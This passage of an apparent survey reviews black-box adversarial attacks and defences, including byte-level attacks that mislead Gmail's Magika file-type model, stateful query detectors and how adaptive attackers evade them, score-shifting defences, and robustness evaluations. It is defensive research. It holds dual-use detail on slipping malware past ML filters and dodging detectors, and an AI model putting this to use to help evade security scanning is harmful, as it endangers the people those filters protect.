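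Magika improved Gmail's defences against ordinary malware but made them depend on a model that nobody had trained to resist attacks. Fratantonio and colleagues had warned that attackers might use the public model to find small changes to a file that would make the model misidentify it.

If Magika gets a file's type wrong, the right scanner may never receive the file. The attacker then doesn't have to fool that scanner, which would be much harder. Malware authors already target file-type checks by other means. *The Video That Plays You* (Lake, 2026) examines a kit that hides malware in a fake MP4 video that can pass such checks.

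### An attack with the real weights

Nasr and colleagues guessed that Gmail was running the public version of Magika. They sent several files through Gmail, and the results were consistent with their guess. The weights were in fact identical, so anyone who downloaded Magika had white-box access to one part of Gmail's malware filter. Few of the systems in the survey by Grosse and colleagues were this exposed.

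Magika's developers supplied the test set of 1,130 files, ten of each type. Nasr and colleagues adapted a gradient-based attack from research on language models and measured the perturbation budget in bytes changed. When the altered file did not have to work, changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. They then required the file to stay valid and tested seven common formats, including PDF, Word and JavaScript. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases, and larger changes succeeded every time.

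These numbers are small partly because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. Thirteen bytes are almost 1% of that, but a minute fraction of a file of several megabytes. The size of the change also matters less here than it does for photographs, because altered malware only has to keep working, not look the same to a person. An attacker could change hundreds of bytes if that helped, so the byte count is mainly useful for comparing defences.

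Fooling Magika was also not enough to get malware through Gmail. The signature scan runs first, and rules based on file extensions block some attachments and send others to the right scanner regardless of how Magika classifies them. Nasr and colleagues delivered one malicious PDF to a second account of their own, but they had to get it past these other checks too. The steps needed to evade those checks may make such a file harder to open on some systems, or make the recipient less willing to open it.

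They report no success rate for the whole filter. The 90% is the share of files that Magika misidentified, and the share of malware that Gmail would have delivered was probably much lower. They also confirmed that the malware still worked, but only for the files in their demonstration.

### Secret seeds, architectures and byte positions

An obvious response was for Gmail to run a different model from the public one. Google owned the model and its training data, so it could retrain whenever it wanted. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who no longer had the deployed weights but knew the training method, could collect similar files and could train surrogate models. To simulate this attacker, they gathered 20 million files from the same two sources as Magika's original training data.

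The simplest change was to retrain the same network from a different random seed. Attacks prepared on one surrogate then fooled the private model only 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, whereas the white-box attack had reached 90% with five. But an attack that fools several surrogates is more likely to transfer, and as the attacker trained more of them, the success rate approached that of the white-box attack. Keeping the seed secret gives little protection because networks that differ only in their seed learn much the same thing.

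Keeping the architecture secret helped somewhat more. An attacker whose only surrogate had a different design from the private model had to change more bytes and succeeded less often. Training surrogates with varied numbers and sizes of layers reduced this disadvantage but did not guarantee success.

Nasr and colleagues also changed which bytes the private model read. It still read 1,536 bytes from each file, but from secret positions up to a few hundred bytes away from the public ones. This made attacks using a single surrogate much less effective. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates, each reading from different positions, brought the success rate back above 90%.

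An adaptive attacker could train fewer surrogates by sending test files to the private model, using its classifications to narrow down the likely byte positions, and training surrogates only for those. The byte positions therefore don't meet Carlini and colleagues' requirement that queries must not reveal a defence's secret.

Adversarial training was less suitable. Nasr and colleagues trained a private model on attacks computed on the public one, much as PubDef does with several public models. The private model resisted changes up to the size used in training, but larger changes succeeded almost every time. Training against 10-byte changes lowered clean accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. Google's systems process hundreds of billions of files a week, so losing two percentage points could mean billions more misidentified files.

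### Changing the public model instead

A firm can also leave its private model unchanged and make the public one a worse surrogate. In *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) studied firms that keep a large model on their servers and publish a smaller version for phones. Across 19 pairs of image classifiers, attackers who had the published model needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the private one.

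Hong and colleagues measure the harm of a release as the attacker's chance of success with the published model minus the chance without it. By this measure, a release is harmless if it doesn't make attacks easier, even if the firm's private model isn't robust.

Their defence, similarity unpairing, trains the public model further so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. In the version that Nasr and colleagues tried on Magika, training minimises

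L(f′(x), y) + λ × cos θ,

where f′ is the public model, L is its ordinary loss, θ is the angle between the two models' gradients with respect to the input, and λ sets how much that angle matters. The second term therefore reduces the cosine on which the strength of a transfer attack depends.

In one CIFAR-10 test by Hong and colleagues, unpairing cut the success rate of attacks with up to 4,000 queries per picture from 100% to 15%, and the public model's accuracy fell by only one percentage point. But when they also compressed the public model to use 8-bit numbers, as a phone might require, attacks succeeded 74% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 97% on ImageNet.

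With Magika, unpairing hindered an attacker who had only the released model. But the attacker could train more surrogates the same way, and with enough of them could reach a 90% success rate by changing far fewer bytes.

### A secret key in front of the model

The defence that Google finally deployed scrambles the 1,536 bytes before they reach the private model. It splits them into 96 blocks of 16 and puts each block through one round of AES, a standard encryption method, with a secret key. The private model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker who knows the method can train a surrogate with another key, but that surrogate learns from very different patterns.

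Ordinary AES encryption uses at least ten rounds. One standard round spreads a change in a single byte to four of the 16 bytes in its block, and two rounds spread it to all 16. More scrambling also makes files harder to classify, so accuracy fell only slightly with one round but substantially with more.

Nasr and colleagues encrypted each block separately, so identical blocks give identical results. Cryptographers usually avoid this because it leaves patterns in the encrypted data, but a classifier needs those patterns to learn. Accuracy fell sharply when they made each block's encryption depend on the previous block. They also used a single round of encryption, which would protect a secret message poorly, but the attacker here never sees the encrypted bytes.

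To test the defence, the researchers trained 512 surrogate models with different keys and seeds, then looked for changes that fooled all of them at once. When the attack changed 50 bytes, it succeeded against the private model only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may have been ordinary mistakes, since changing many bytes at random also makes the model misclassify files. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

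This attacker had considerable resources. Fratantonio and colleagues took almost seven days to train the original Magika on a machine with one high-end consumer graphics card. At that rate, training 512 surrogates would take nearly ten years on one machine, or about a week on 512 machines.

Earlier defences with secret keys are a reason for caution. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposed scrambling images with a key and reported that the method withstood attacks built on surrogate models trained with other keys. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022), Rusu, Calian and colleagues reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 0%. Their attacker had the classifier's weights but not the key, and trained a replacement for the secret scrambling step that worked with those weights.

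Rusu and colleagues' own keyed defence kept 75.64% accuracy against attacks from ten surrogates with other keys, but only 35.32% against the attack with a trained replacement. Nasr and colleagues tested the Gmail defence with surrogates that used other keys, so their 20% figure may be far too optimistic if the private weights leak. They acknowledge that an attacker with full access or a large enough query budget could still succeed.

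The key is also harder to replace than an ordinary encryption key. The model was trained on bytes scrambled with the old key, so Google would have to retrain it to use a new one.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to make Magika hard enough to attack that it was no longer the weakest part of the filter. The defence clearly makes transfer attacks on Magika harder. It is less clear whether Magika is still the weakest part, because they did not measure how hard it is to get past Gmail's other checks.

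### Whether to release the model

The white-box attack was possible only because Google had published the weights that Gmail used. Nasr and colleagues accept that open release may make attacks easier, but argue that it also lets researchers study real systems and develop better defences. The malware-analysis services VirusTotal and abuse.ch also use the model, according to Google's *Magika* project page. Google has kept publishing the model since the study, and its *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports over a million downloads a month and support for more than 200 file types.

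The Gmail study offers only limited support for open release, because Nasr and colleagues worked at Google and Google DeepMind, and several of them had helped build Magika. They could probably have found the same weakness if Google had never published the model. Outside researchers could not have computed the white-box attack without the release, but the study doesn't show how often outsiders find and report such problems.

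Nasr and colleagues also conclude that the public version gives attackers no advantage against a private model with a defence like theirs. But they report no comparison between attackers who had the public version and attackers who did not, which they would need to show this. Their result does limit any advantage. By Hong and colleagues' measure, if the attack with 50 changed bytes succeeds 20% of the time, the release cannot have added more than 20 percentage points to its success rate.

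Using a separate private model protects Gmail, but not the people who run the downloaded version. Attackers have the downloaded model's weights and can use them to compute white-box attacks. Nasr and colleagues released the code for their defence and withheld the code for their attack, but could not share the training data. Another organisation that wanted the same protection would have to collect its own files and train a model with its own key. Google's training data for Magika 1.0 came to more than three terabytes.

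## Detecting and disturbing an attacker's queries

An attacker who can send enough queries could defeat even the model that Google deployed in Gmail. Whoever runs the interface to a model can make query attacks harder without changing the model itself. A stateful defence stores past queries and looks for sequences that resemble an attack in progress. Other defences alter the answers so that an attacker learns less from each one. Most of these methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so a customer could also use them to protect a bought-in API.

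### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A query attack sends many slightly different versions of one picture. Each may look harmless on its own, but ordinary users rarely send hundreds of near-copies. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first detector built on this observation.

The detector keeps a separate buffer of past queries for each account. When a new picture arrives, a small neural network called an encoder turns it into 256 numbers, and pictures that look alike get similar numbers. The detector finds the 50 stored pictures closest to the new one and averages their distances from it. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears the buffer.

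An attacker could more easily evade a detector that compared pixels directly. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, adding 0.05 to every value in a CIFAR-10 picture barely changes how it looks but moves it an ℓ2 distance of 2.77, more than the usual ℓ∞ budget allows. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to give similar numbers to shifted, rotated and brightened versions of the same picture.

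The detector was tested on two attacks that use only the model's predicted labels. NES, which estimates gradients, needed 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, the highest rate possible because the detector needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison. The attacks still succeeded every time, but the attacker would have needed a new account after each detection.

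Newer attacks need far fewer accounts. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found that six standard attacks could get past the same detector with 2 to 21 accounts. Some of these attacks had an easier task, since they could read scores or succeed by causing any mistake, but the number of accounts fell mostly because the attacks needed fewer queries.

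Blacklight, a detector published in 2022, compares each query with those from all accounts, so opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker. As Feng and colleagues describe it, Blacklight first rounds the pixel values in steps of 50 on the 0–255 scale. It then slides a short window along the picture and computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if any value changes, for each stretch of values. Blacklight keeps 50 of these hashes as the picture's fingerprint.

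Blacklight rounds a picture's pixel values before hashing them, so a small change to the picture leaves most of its hashes the same. If about half of them match those of any one earlier picture, the service rejects the query, regardless of who sent it. In tests by Feng and colleagues, none of the six standard attacks succeeded against Blacklight.

### Choosing the threshold

Every such detector needs a threshold for how similar two queries may be. In this invented example, the numbers are distances from each query to the most similar earlier one:

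- **Ten attack queries:** 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8
- **Ten harmless queries:** 4, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15

| Flag everything below | Attack queries caught | Attack queries missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 8.5 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold completely separates an attacker's queries from ordinary ones. How much a missed query matters depends on what the service does after a detection. If it closes the account, it needs to catch only one query. Assuming an independent 60% chance of catching each query, ten queries would all get through about once in 10,000 attempts. If the service merely refuses to answer the queries it catches, the attacker still gets answers to the other 40%.

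False alarms add up in the same way. Chen and colleagues set their detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. A customer who sent 1,000 unrelated pictures would then have about a 63% chance of wrongly losing their account. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service may need a lower false-alarm rate.

### A formal limit on detection

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived an upper limit on the detection rate for a given rate of false alarms. Let H be the function that turns a picture into the features the detector compares. The detector flags a query if its features are within a distance τ of an earlier query's features. The proof makes three assumptions:

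- H roughly preserves distances. For any two pictures, K_L × ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U × ‖x₁ − x₂‖, where K_L and K_U are fixed constants.
- The attacker probes around a picture x by adding Gaussian noise δ, with standard deviation β in each of the d pixel values.
- A false alarm occurs when the features of two natural pictures are within τ of each other.

By the left-hand inequality, the detector can catch a probe only if ‖δ‖ ≤ τ/K_L. A larger τ therefore makes detection easier, but the false-alarm rate limits how large τ can be. Let M be the average distance between two natural pictures. By the right-hand inequality, any two pictures closer than τ/K_U cause a false alarm, so pairs that cause none must be further apart than that. Markov's inequality says that a distance with average M can exceed τ/K_U in at most a share K_U × M/τ of cases. If a is the false-alarm rate, then 1 − a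 ≤ K_U × M/τ, and so τ ≤ K_U × M/(1 − a). Combining the two steps gives

detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ R ), with R = (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − a).

The noise has a typical length of β√d, so the limit falls as the attacker spreads the probes more widely.

This limit is very loose for realistic attacks. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% increases R by less than 1%. The limit also stays close to 100% until the noise is about as long as the distance between two unrelated pictures. For a CIFAR-10 picture, √d is about 55. If M were 15 and the two constants were equal, the limit would begin to matter only at a β of about 0.27, and noise that strong would be plainly visible.

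The definition of a false alarm is generous too, because it covers one pair of pictures and a real store may hold millions. If a harmless query had a one-in-a-million chance of matching any given picture, most harmless queries would match something in a store of a million pictures. Blacklight also doesn't satisfy the first assumption, since its hashes change abruptly.

Hooda and colleagues ran more useful experiments on Blacklight and PIHA, a similar detector that computes its hashes from colour and texture. On both small pictures and ImageNet photographs, a higher detection rate always came with more false alarms, and wider probing made the trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both detectors did badly once β exceeded 0.01.

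Wider probing also made the attacker's gradient estimates less accurate, and following them raised the model's loss by less. A detector can therefore slow an attack even when it misses many of the queries.

### Attackers who plan for the detector

Chen and colleagues tested their detector against attacks that disguised each query to look less like the others. The best of these succeeded on 76% of pictures and triggered 97 detections on average, far fewer than the standard attacks triggered. They concluded that an adaptive attacker could weaken the detector but not defeat it.

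Feng and colleagues then defeated four stateful defences: Chen and colleagues' detector, Blacklight, PIHA and a detector for malware on industrial devices. Against each, at least one attack succeeded about 99% of the time. When they relaxed Blacklight's distance threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, so that it also flagged less similar pictures, its false alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack they tried still succeeded on more than 63% of pictures. At commercial prices, getting round a defence added from under $1 to about $18 to the cost of an adversarial example.

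Blacklight compares each new query only with its single closest match, so an attacker can evade it by keeping every pair of queries just below the similarity limit. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead examines the whole history of queries. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, which gradually joins related queries into groups. It then adds up the similarities within each group and uses a statistical test to find groups with unusually high totals. A small neural network examines how the queries in those groups connect and discards the false alarms.

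Suppose each of 200 attack queries shares only 30% of its hashes with the query it is linked to. A detector with a 50% limit would flag none of them, but the group's overlaps would add up to about 60. Two harmless pictures with the same overlap would have a total of 0.3.

In tests on four image datasets, adaptive attacks like those Feng and colleagues developed succeeded 4.08% of the time against this defence, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. Square Attack on CIFAR-10 had the highest success rate against this defence, at 20%, because it sometimes succeeded within ten queries and the defence examines only groups of more than 15.

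These attacks adapt to a defence's answers, but researchers designed them to beat detectors that compare pairs of queries. Li and colleagues argue that spreading the queries out further would make the attacks fail, but they did not test an attack designed to avoid forming a large group. The 4.08% is therefore better evidence that the defence works against existing attacks than that it would work against an attacker who has studied it.

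*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) addresses attacks on malware classifiers, in which an attacker adds features of harmless programs to a malicious one until the classifier accepts it. Successive queries can differ much more than in an attack on an image classifier, so similarity between queries is a weaker sign of an attack. *MalProtect* combines similarity with several other signs, such as how unusual a program's features are compared with ordinary software. A second model learns how much weight to give each sign.

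Against attackers who knew only the classifier's answers, MalProtect let at most about 18% of attacks through, compared with 60% or more in most tests of earlier stateful defences. Part of this gap may come from how Rashid and Such adapted the earlier defences, which were designed for other tasks. An encoder trained on pictures, for example, is useless for malware. The attackers also didn't know MalProtect was there. When they had the classifier's training data as well, the maximum rose only to about 20%.

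Rashid and Such also tried an attack that used full knowledge of MalProtect, and it did little better. But they tested only one such strategy, on two Android datasets and with a single underlying classifier. Some stronger settings made the attack less successful, probably because they removed features that helped the malware pass as harmless. A better-designed attack might therefore succeed more often.

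### Accounts, shared traffic and storage

Pooling every account's queries stops attackers from hiding an attack by spreading it over many accounts, but it also requires comparing each customer's pictures with everyone else's. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that harmless pictures can be very similar, as stills from a security camera are. When Li and colleagues used frames from YouTube videos as queries, the defences Blacklight and PIHA wrongly flagged 31.68% and 23.66% of them. Their own defence flagged 0.23%, because harmless frames formed many small, scattered groups.

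One detector, described in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, flags accounts that send many inputs close to a decision boundary, where the model gives its top two classes nearly equal scores. It might avoid wrongly flagging a security camera, but an attacker whose queries are that close to the boundary may already have nearly succeeded.

Storing a single account's queries is cheap. Chen and colleagues considered a customer who sends 1,800 pictures a minute, the maximum Google's image service allowed at the time. Keeping 100 hours of that customer's queries would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost about 14 cents a month.

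If the buffer holds a fixed number of queries, an attacker can push out old ones by sending unrelated pictures. Chen and colleagues estimated that doing this to a buffer of 10,000 would raise the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to $1,500. A buffer shared by all customers fills much faster. MalProtect kept the last 10,000 queries in its experiments, but a service that handles hundreds of billions of files a week, as Google's systems do, would receive that many in less than a tenth of a second. MalProtect also took up to 0.6 seconds per query to check a full history.

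Services with large shared stores of queries have to clear them from time to time. Blacklight clears its store about once a day, as do Li and colleagues. An attacker could stop just before being detected and continue after the reset. Li and colleagues estimate that an attack would take 333 days this way, given that it needs 6,721 queries on average and is detected after about 20.

Attacks vary widely around the average. The quickest one tested on CIFAR-10 needed only 167 queries, and the defence detected it after about 45. By the same calculation, that attack would take four days.

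A stateful defence can't detect a transfer attack while it is being prepared, because the attacker sends the target only the finished picture. Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which requires the defender to be able to retrain the model. The training cut the success rate of a simple transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, about the same as the retrained model's error rate on clean pictures, which had nearly doubled from 7.8% to 14.6%. Stronger transfer attacks have since done much more damage to models trained this way.

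### Counting the queries that cost the most

Papers on query attacks usually report the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure when the target is a filter for forbidden content. Uploading an acceptable holiday photograph costs an attacker almost nothing, but a picture that the filter recognises as forbidden may get the account suspended. They measure the cost of an attack as

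cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is the basic cost of each one, Q_flagged is the number that the filter classifies as forbidden, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each of those. "Flagged" here refers to the filter's own answer. It does not mean that a stateful defence has noticed the attack.

Tests of five label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier used the picture's original class to represent forbidden content. At least half of the queries were flagged. RayS was the most efficient attack, but 244 of its 328 queries were flagged.

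Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images with two versions of RayS. The standard version used 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. A version designed to trigger the filter less often used 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. The standard version used fewer queries overall, but if each flagged query counts as 1,000 ordinary ones, its total is about 172,000, compared with about 79,000 for the other version.

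Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. A ratio of 1,000 is plausible for a social network. Under the rules that Meta published at the time, an account could not post for a day after seven violations, while users could upload 1,000 photographs in a single album. If an attacker abandoned each account after seven violations, the standard attack would take 25 accounts and the other would take 12.

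This favours the defender, who can increase the penalty for a flagged query without improving the model. The attacker may also need many more queries to avoid being flagged. For attacks limited under the ℓ2 norm, the versions designed to avoid the filter made at least 350 times as many queries in total, which would give a stateful defence far more to detect. The measure is less useful for a general image-labelling service, where no class is forbidden and every query counts the same.

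### Adding noise to the input

A query attack that uses the model's scores depends on small differences between them. Adding fresh random noise to every input can hide those differences. This takes almost no extra computation and requires no access to the model's weights. It helped PubDef, for example, which resists transfer attacks but is weak against query attacks.

The noise also makes some correct answers wrong. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that each model had classified correctly. Across three models and two noise levels, between 1.4% and 4.3% of the answers became wrong. The noise can also affect calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right. Noise shifts the scores unpredictably, so a customer who relies on them gets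 slightly different scores each time.

Input noise can hinder decision-based attacks too, because an input near a decision boundary may get a different label each time. An attacker can average out the noise by repeating queries, but halving the error takes four times as many queries. A stateful defence can easily detect those repeats, so the two methods should work well together.

### Shifting the scores

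A service can also run the model normally and then alter the scores without changing the label, so clean accuracy stays the same. An attacker who reads scores usually tries to reduce the margin, the gap between the two highest scores, until another class overtakes the original one and the attack succeeds.

A 2022 defence called AAA reports a false margin. Its simplest version divides the possible margins into intervals of 6 units and reverses the direction within each one, so a true margin of 5 is reported as 1 and a true margin of 1 as 5. An attacker who follows the reported margin downwards therefore moves away from success, but an attacker who suspects this can try the opposite direction.

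The Dashed Line Defense makes both directions unreliable. It splits each interval into many narrow stripes. In half of them the reported margin falls as the true margin falls, and in the other half it rises. For a true margin L between 0 and 6, the main version reports either

1.8 + 0.7 × L or 1.8 − 0.3 × L,

depending on the stripe. An attack that gradually reduced the true margin might see these values:

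| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 4.9 | 5.23 |
| 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 4.0 | 0.60 |
| 3.0 | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 3.20 |
| 1.0 | 2.50 |

The step from 4.9 to 4.5 looks like a large improvement, but every positive margin below 4.5 looks worse than 4.5. An attack that accepts only apparent improvements gets stuck there unless it can jump past zero in one step.

Fu and colleagues tested the defences with Square Attack, using up to 2,500 queries per picture and a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. They also tried three modified versions of the attack, one of which reversed direction when it stopped making progress. The table gives the share of initially correct pictures that one model, WideResNet-50, still classified correctly.

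| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Most damaging of the four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Input noise, lower level | 97.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Input noise, higher level | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, simplest version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, later version | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

AAA did well until the attacker reversed direction, while the Dashed Line Defense lost much less. The comparison with noise is less certain, because none of the four versions repeats queries to average the noise out.

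Fu and colleagues also prove that the standard attack almost never succeeds against a randomised version of their defence, even with unlimited queries. The proof assumes that the margin starts at 6 or more and that each step changes the scores only slightly. In the experiments, the standard attack succeeded on more than a quarter of the pictures, so these assumptions must often fail.

The defence can seriously distort confidence. If the margin is between raw scores and only two classes matter, a true margin of 4.5 means 98.9% confidence, while the reported margin of 0.45 means 61%. Fu and colleagues limit how far the margin can move, but they don't measure calibration in their main experiments. A hospital that sends uncertain cases to a doctor could not safely rely on these scores.

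*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that limits this distortion directly. For each input, it searches for altered probabilities that would give an attacker a gradient pointing as far as possible from the true one, while keeping the top label the same and limiting the total size of the changes. With a limit of 0.2, for example, it could move at most 10 percentage points from one class to another. The limit bounds the harm to calibration but doesn't remove it.

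The defence contains no randomness, so repeating a query doesn't help the attacker. Javeri and colleagues report that it made several models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet more robust to score-based attacks without reducing their clean accuracy. However, the defender has to compute the model's gradients for every query. The model's owner can do this without retraining, but a customer with only API access can't compute the gradients.

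AAA, the Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion all leave the label unchanged, so they don't affect decision-based attacks, which use only the label. The attacker may lose little by ignoring the scores. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, RayS typically needed only 328 queries to fool an undefended ImageNet model within a perturbation limit of 8/255. Fu and colleagues allowed their score-based attacker more than seven times as many queries and a larger perturbation limit.

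## What defence evaluations show about real attacks

A defender choosing between these methods must rely mostly on laboratory scores, which depend heavily on the attacker the researchers assumed. Two large comparisons tested defences against attackers without the model's weights, which is the usual situation according to the practitioner survey by Grosse and colleagues. The results of the two comparisons look contradictory, because most of the defences added little protection in one and most of the attacks failed in the other.

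### Nine defences and an attacker with training data

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences, most of them from leading machine-learning conferences. Some alter each picture before classifying it, some combine several networks, and some reject pictures that look suspicious. They left out adversarial training because it can be added to almost any other defence, so including it would have made it hard to tell where the protection came from.

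The study used two attackers, both of whom train a surrogate and prepare transfer attacks on it. The weaker one has all the training pictures and their original labels but can't query the defended model. The stronger one sends training pictures to the defended model and trains the surrogate on the labels it returns. This attacker also generates extra pictures, much as Papernot and colleagues did against MetaMind. Starting from the full training set, the stronger attacker needs hundreds of thousands of queries. Mahmood and colleagues call this attack "adaptive", but it adapts to the defence only by training on those labels and uses no knowledge of how the defence works.

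Both attackers ran six standard gradient attacks on their surrogates, using CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. For each attack, Mahmood and colleagues subtracted the undefended network's accuracy from the defended network's. On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points against every attack.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attack that did the most damage to the undefended network. The last five columns give the share of the training pictures that the stronger attacker started with.

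| Defence | Clean | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 79.3% | 59.7% | 42.6% | 39.2% | 25.9% |
| BUZz: several networks must agree | 75.7% | 99.3% | 97.1% | 94.7% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| Odds: rejects pictures that react oddly to noise | 71.4% | 89.7% | 75.8% | 61.1% | 58.8% | 57.8% |
| BaRT: up to ten random transformations | 48.7% | 46.8% | 38.9% | 41.8% | 39.1% | 38.2% |
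| ComDefend: compresses and restores the picture | 88.5% | 90.2% | 67.5% | 35.9% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| k-WTA: units that make gradients unreliable | 87.5% | 77.5% | 33.9% | 18.5% | 14.9% | 13.5% |

The attack was much more effective when the attacker had more of the training data. It reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 79.3% with 500 pictures, or 1% of the training set, and to 25.9% with all 50,000. No defence could have raised accuracy by 25 points against the attacker with 500 pictures, because the undefended network was wrong on only 20.7% of the altered pictures. The finding that seven of the nine defences were weak therefore applies to an attacker who has the training set, as anyone does when a firm trains on public data. It is much weaker evidence about an outsider with a few hundred examples.

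Attackers need less data when the images are easier to classify. On Fashion-MNIST, the same attack cut the undefended network's accuracy to 47.5% when the attacker had 1% of the training set and to 13.5% when they had a quarter of it. Having the rest made little further difference.

BUZz was the only defence to raise accuracy under attack by more than 25 points on both datasets, but it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 17 points. Its accuracy under attack is higher than its clean accuracy largely because a rejected picture counts as a failed attack. By that measure, a system that rejected every picture would be perfectly robust. Rejecting pictures does help, though, because it gives the attacker fewer labels for training a surrogate.

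The Odds defence did well on CIFAR-10 but added only 2.4 points on Fashion-MNIST against the same attack with the full training set, so a defender can't assume a score on one kind of picture will carry over to another.

The k-WTA result is a clear example of gradient masking, which does not protect against an attacker with a surrogate model. Under the strongest attack, the defended network was about half as accurate as the undefended one.

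Other re-evaluations have had similar results. Croce and colleagues re-measured nine test-time defences and found that all were weaker than they had first seemed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that most of twelve published language-model defences were far weaker under adaptive testing than first reported.

### Black-box attacks on adversarially trained models

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested the defence that Mahmood and colleagues had left out. They ran transfer attacks, query attacks and combinations of the two on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 4/255. They measured attack success rate as the share of pictures for which the attack changed the model's answer.

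Three of the newest attacks usually fooled an ordinary ResNet-50. LGV, a transfer attack, succeeded on 90% of pictures, while TREMBA and BASES, which combine surrogates with queries, succeeded on 90% and 81%. The table shows how they did against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and against Swin-L, the most robust model in the study.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Robust ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
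|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | Surrogate only | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES | Surrogates and queries | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | Surrogates and queries | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Square Attack | Scores only | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack | The model's weights | 43.8% | 26.0% |

In these tests, the models that best withstood an attacker with the weights also tended to withstand attackers without them. One would expect this if the white-box robustness is real and does not come from masked gradients.

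One exception was a model that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It came second in the study under AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks were more effective against it than against older models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that attacks prepared on ordinary surrogates exploit the ordinary network inside it. Larger versions of the same robust model also resisted AutoAttack better, but they resisted black-box attacks no better. A white-box ranking is therefore a good guide for choosing a kind of defence, but a poor one for choosing between similar models.

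The attacks in the table used ordinary surrogates. When Djilani and colleagues also gave BASES robust surrogates, its success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. One of those surrogates was a smaller model that Swin-L's developers had trained in the same way, so this was a fairly hard test of the defence. BASES still succeeded only about half as often as AutoAttack.

Robust surrogates were a bad choice against an ordinary target. They lowered BASES's success rate against the undefended ResNet-50 from 81% to 18%, and the average across all the attacks by 35 percentage points. An attacker has to guess whether the target is robust, but one who can submit two pictures can try both kinds of surrogate.

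This conflicts with the finding by Awad and colleagues that adversarially trained surrogates work better against ordinary targets too. The most likely reason is that the two studies used surrogates with different levels of robustness. Awad and colleagues trained theirs against changes of only 2/255, while Djilani and colleagues chose some of the most robust models available. A little robustness seems to make a surrogate smoother and more useful, but too much seems to make it too different from an ordinary network.

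The two comparisons conflict less than they seem to. Most of the defences that Mahmood and colleagues tested failed because they were weak, and some had already failed against white-box attacks designed for them. Their failure doesn't mean that an attacker without the weights can beat any defence. But the results for adversarially trained models are also incomplete. None of the attacks in *RobustBlack* trains a surrogate on the target's outputs, the method that was so effective on CIFAR-10, and neither study tried that method on an adversarially trained model.

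The budget matters too. At 16/255, three of the attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time against the robust ResNet-50.

### Test conditions that change the ranking

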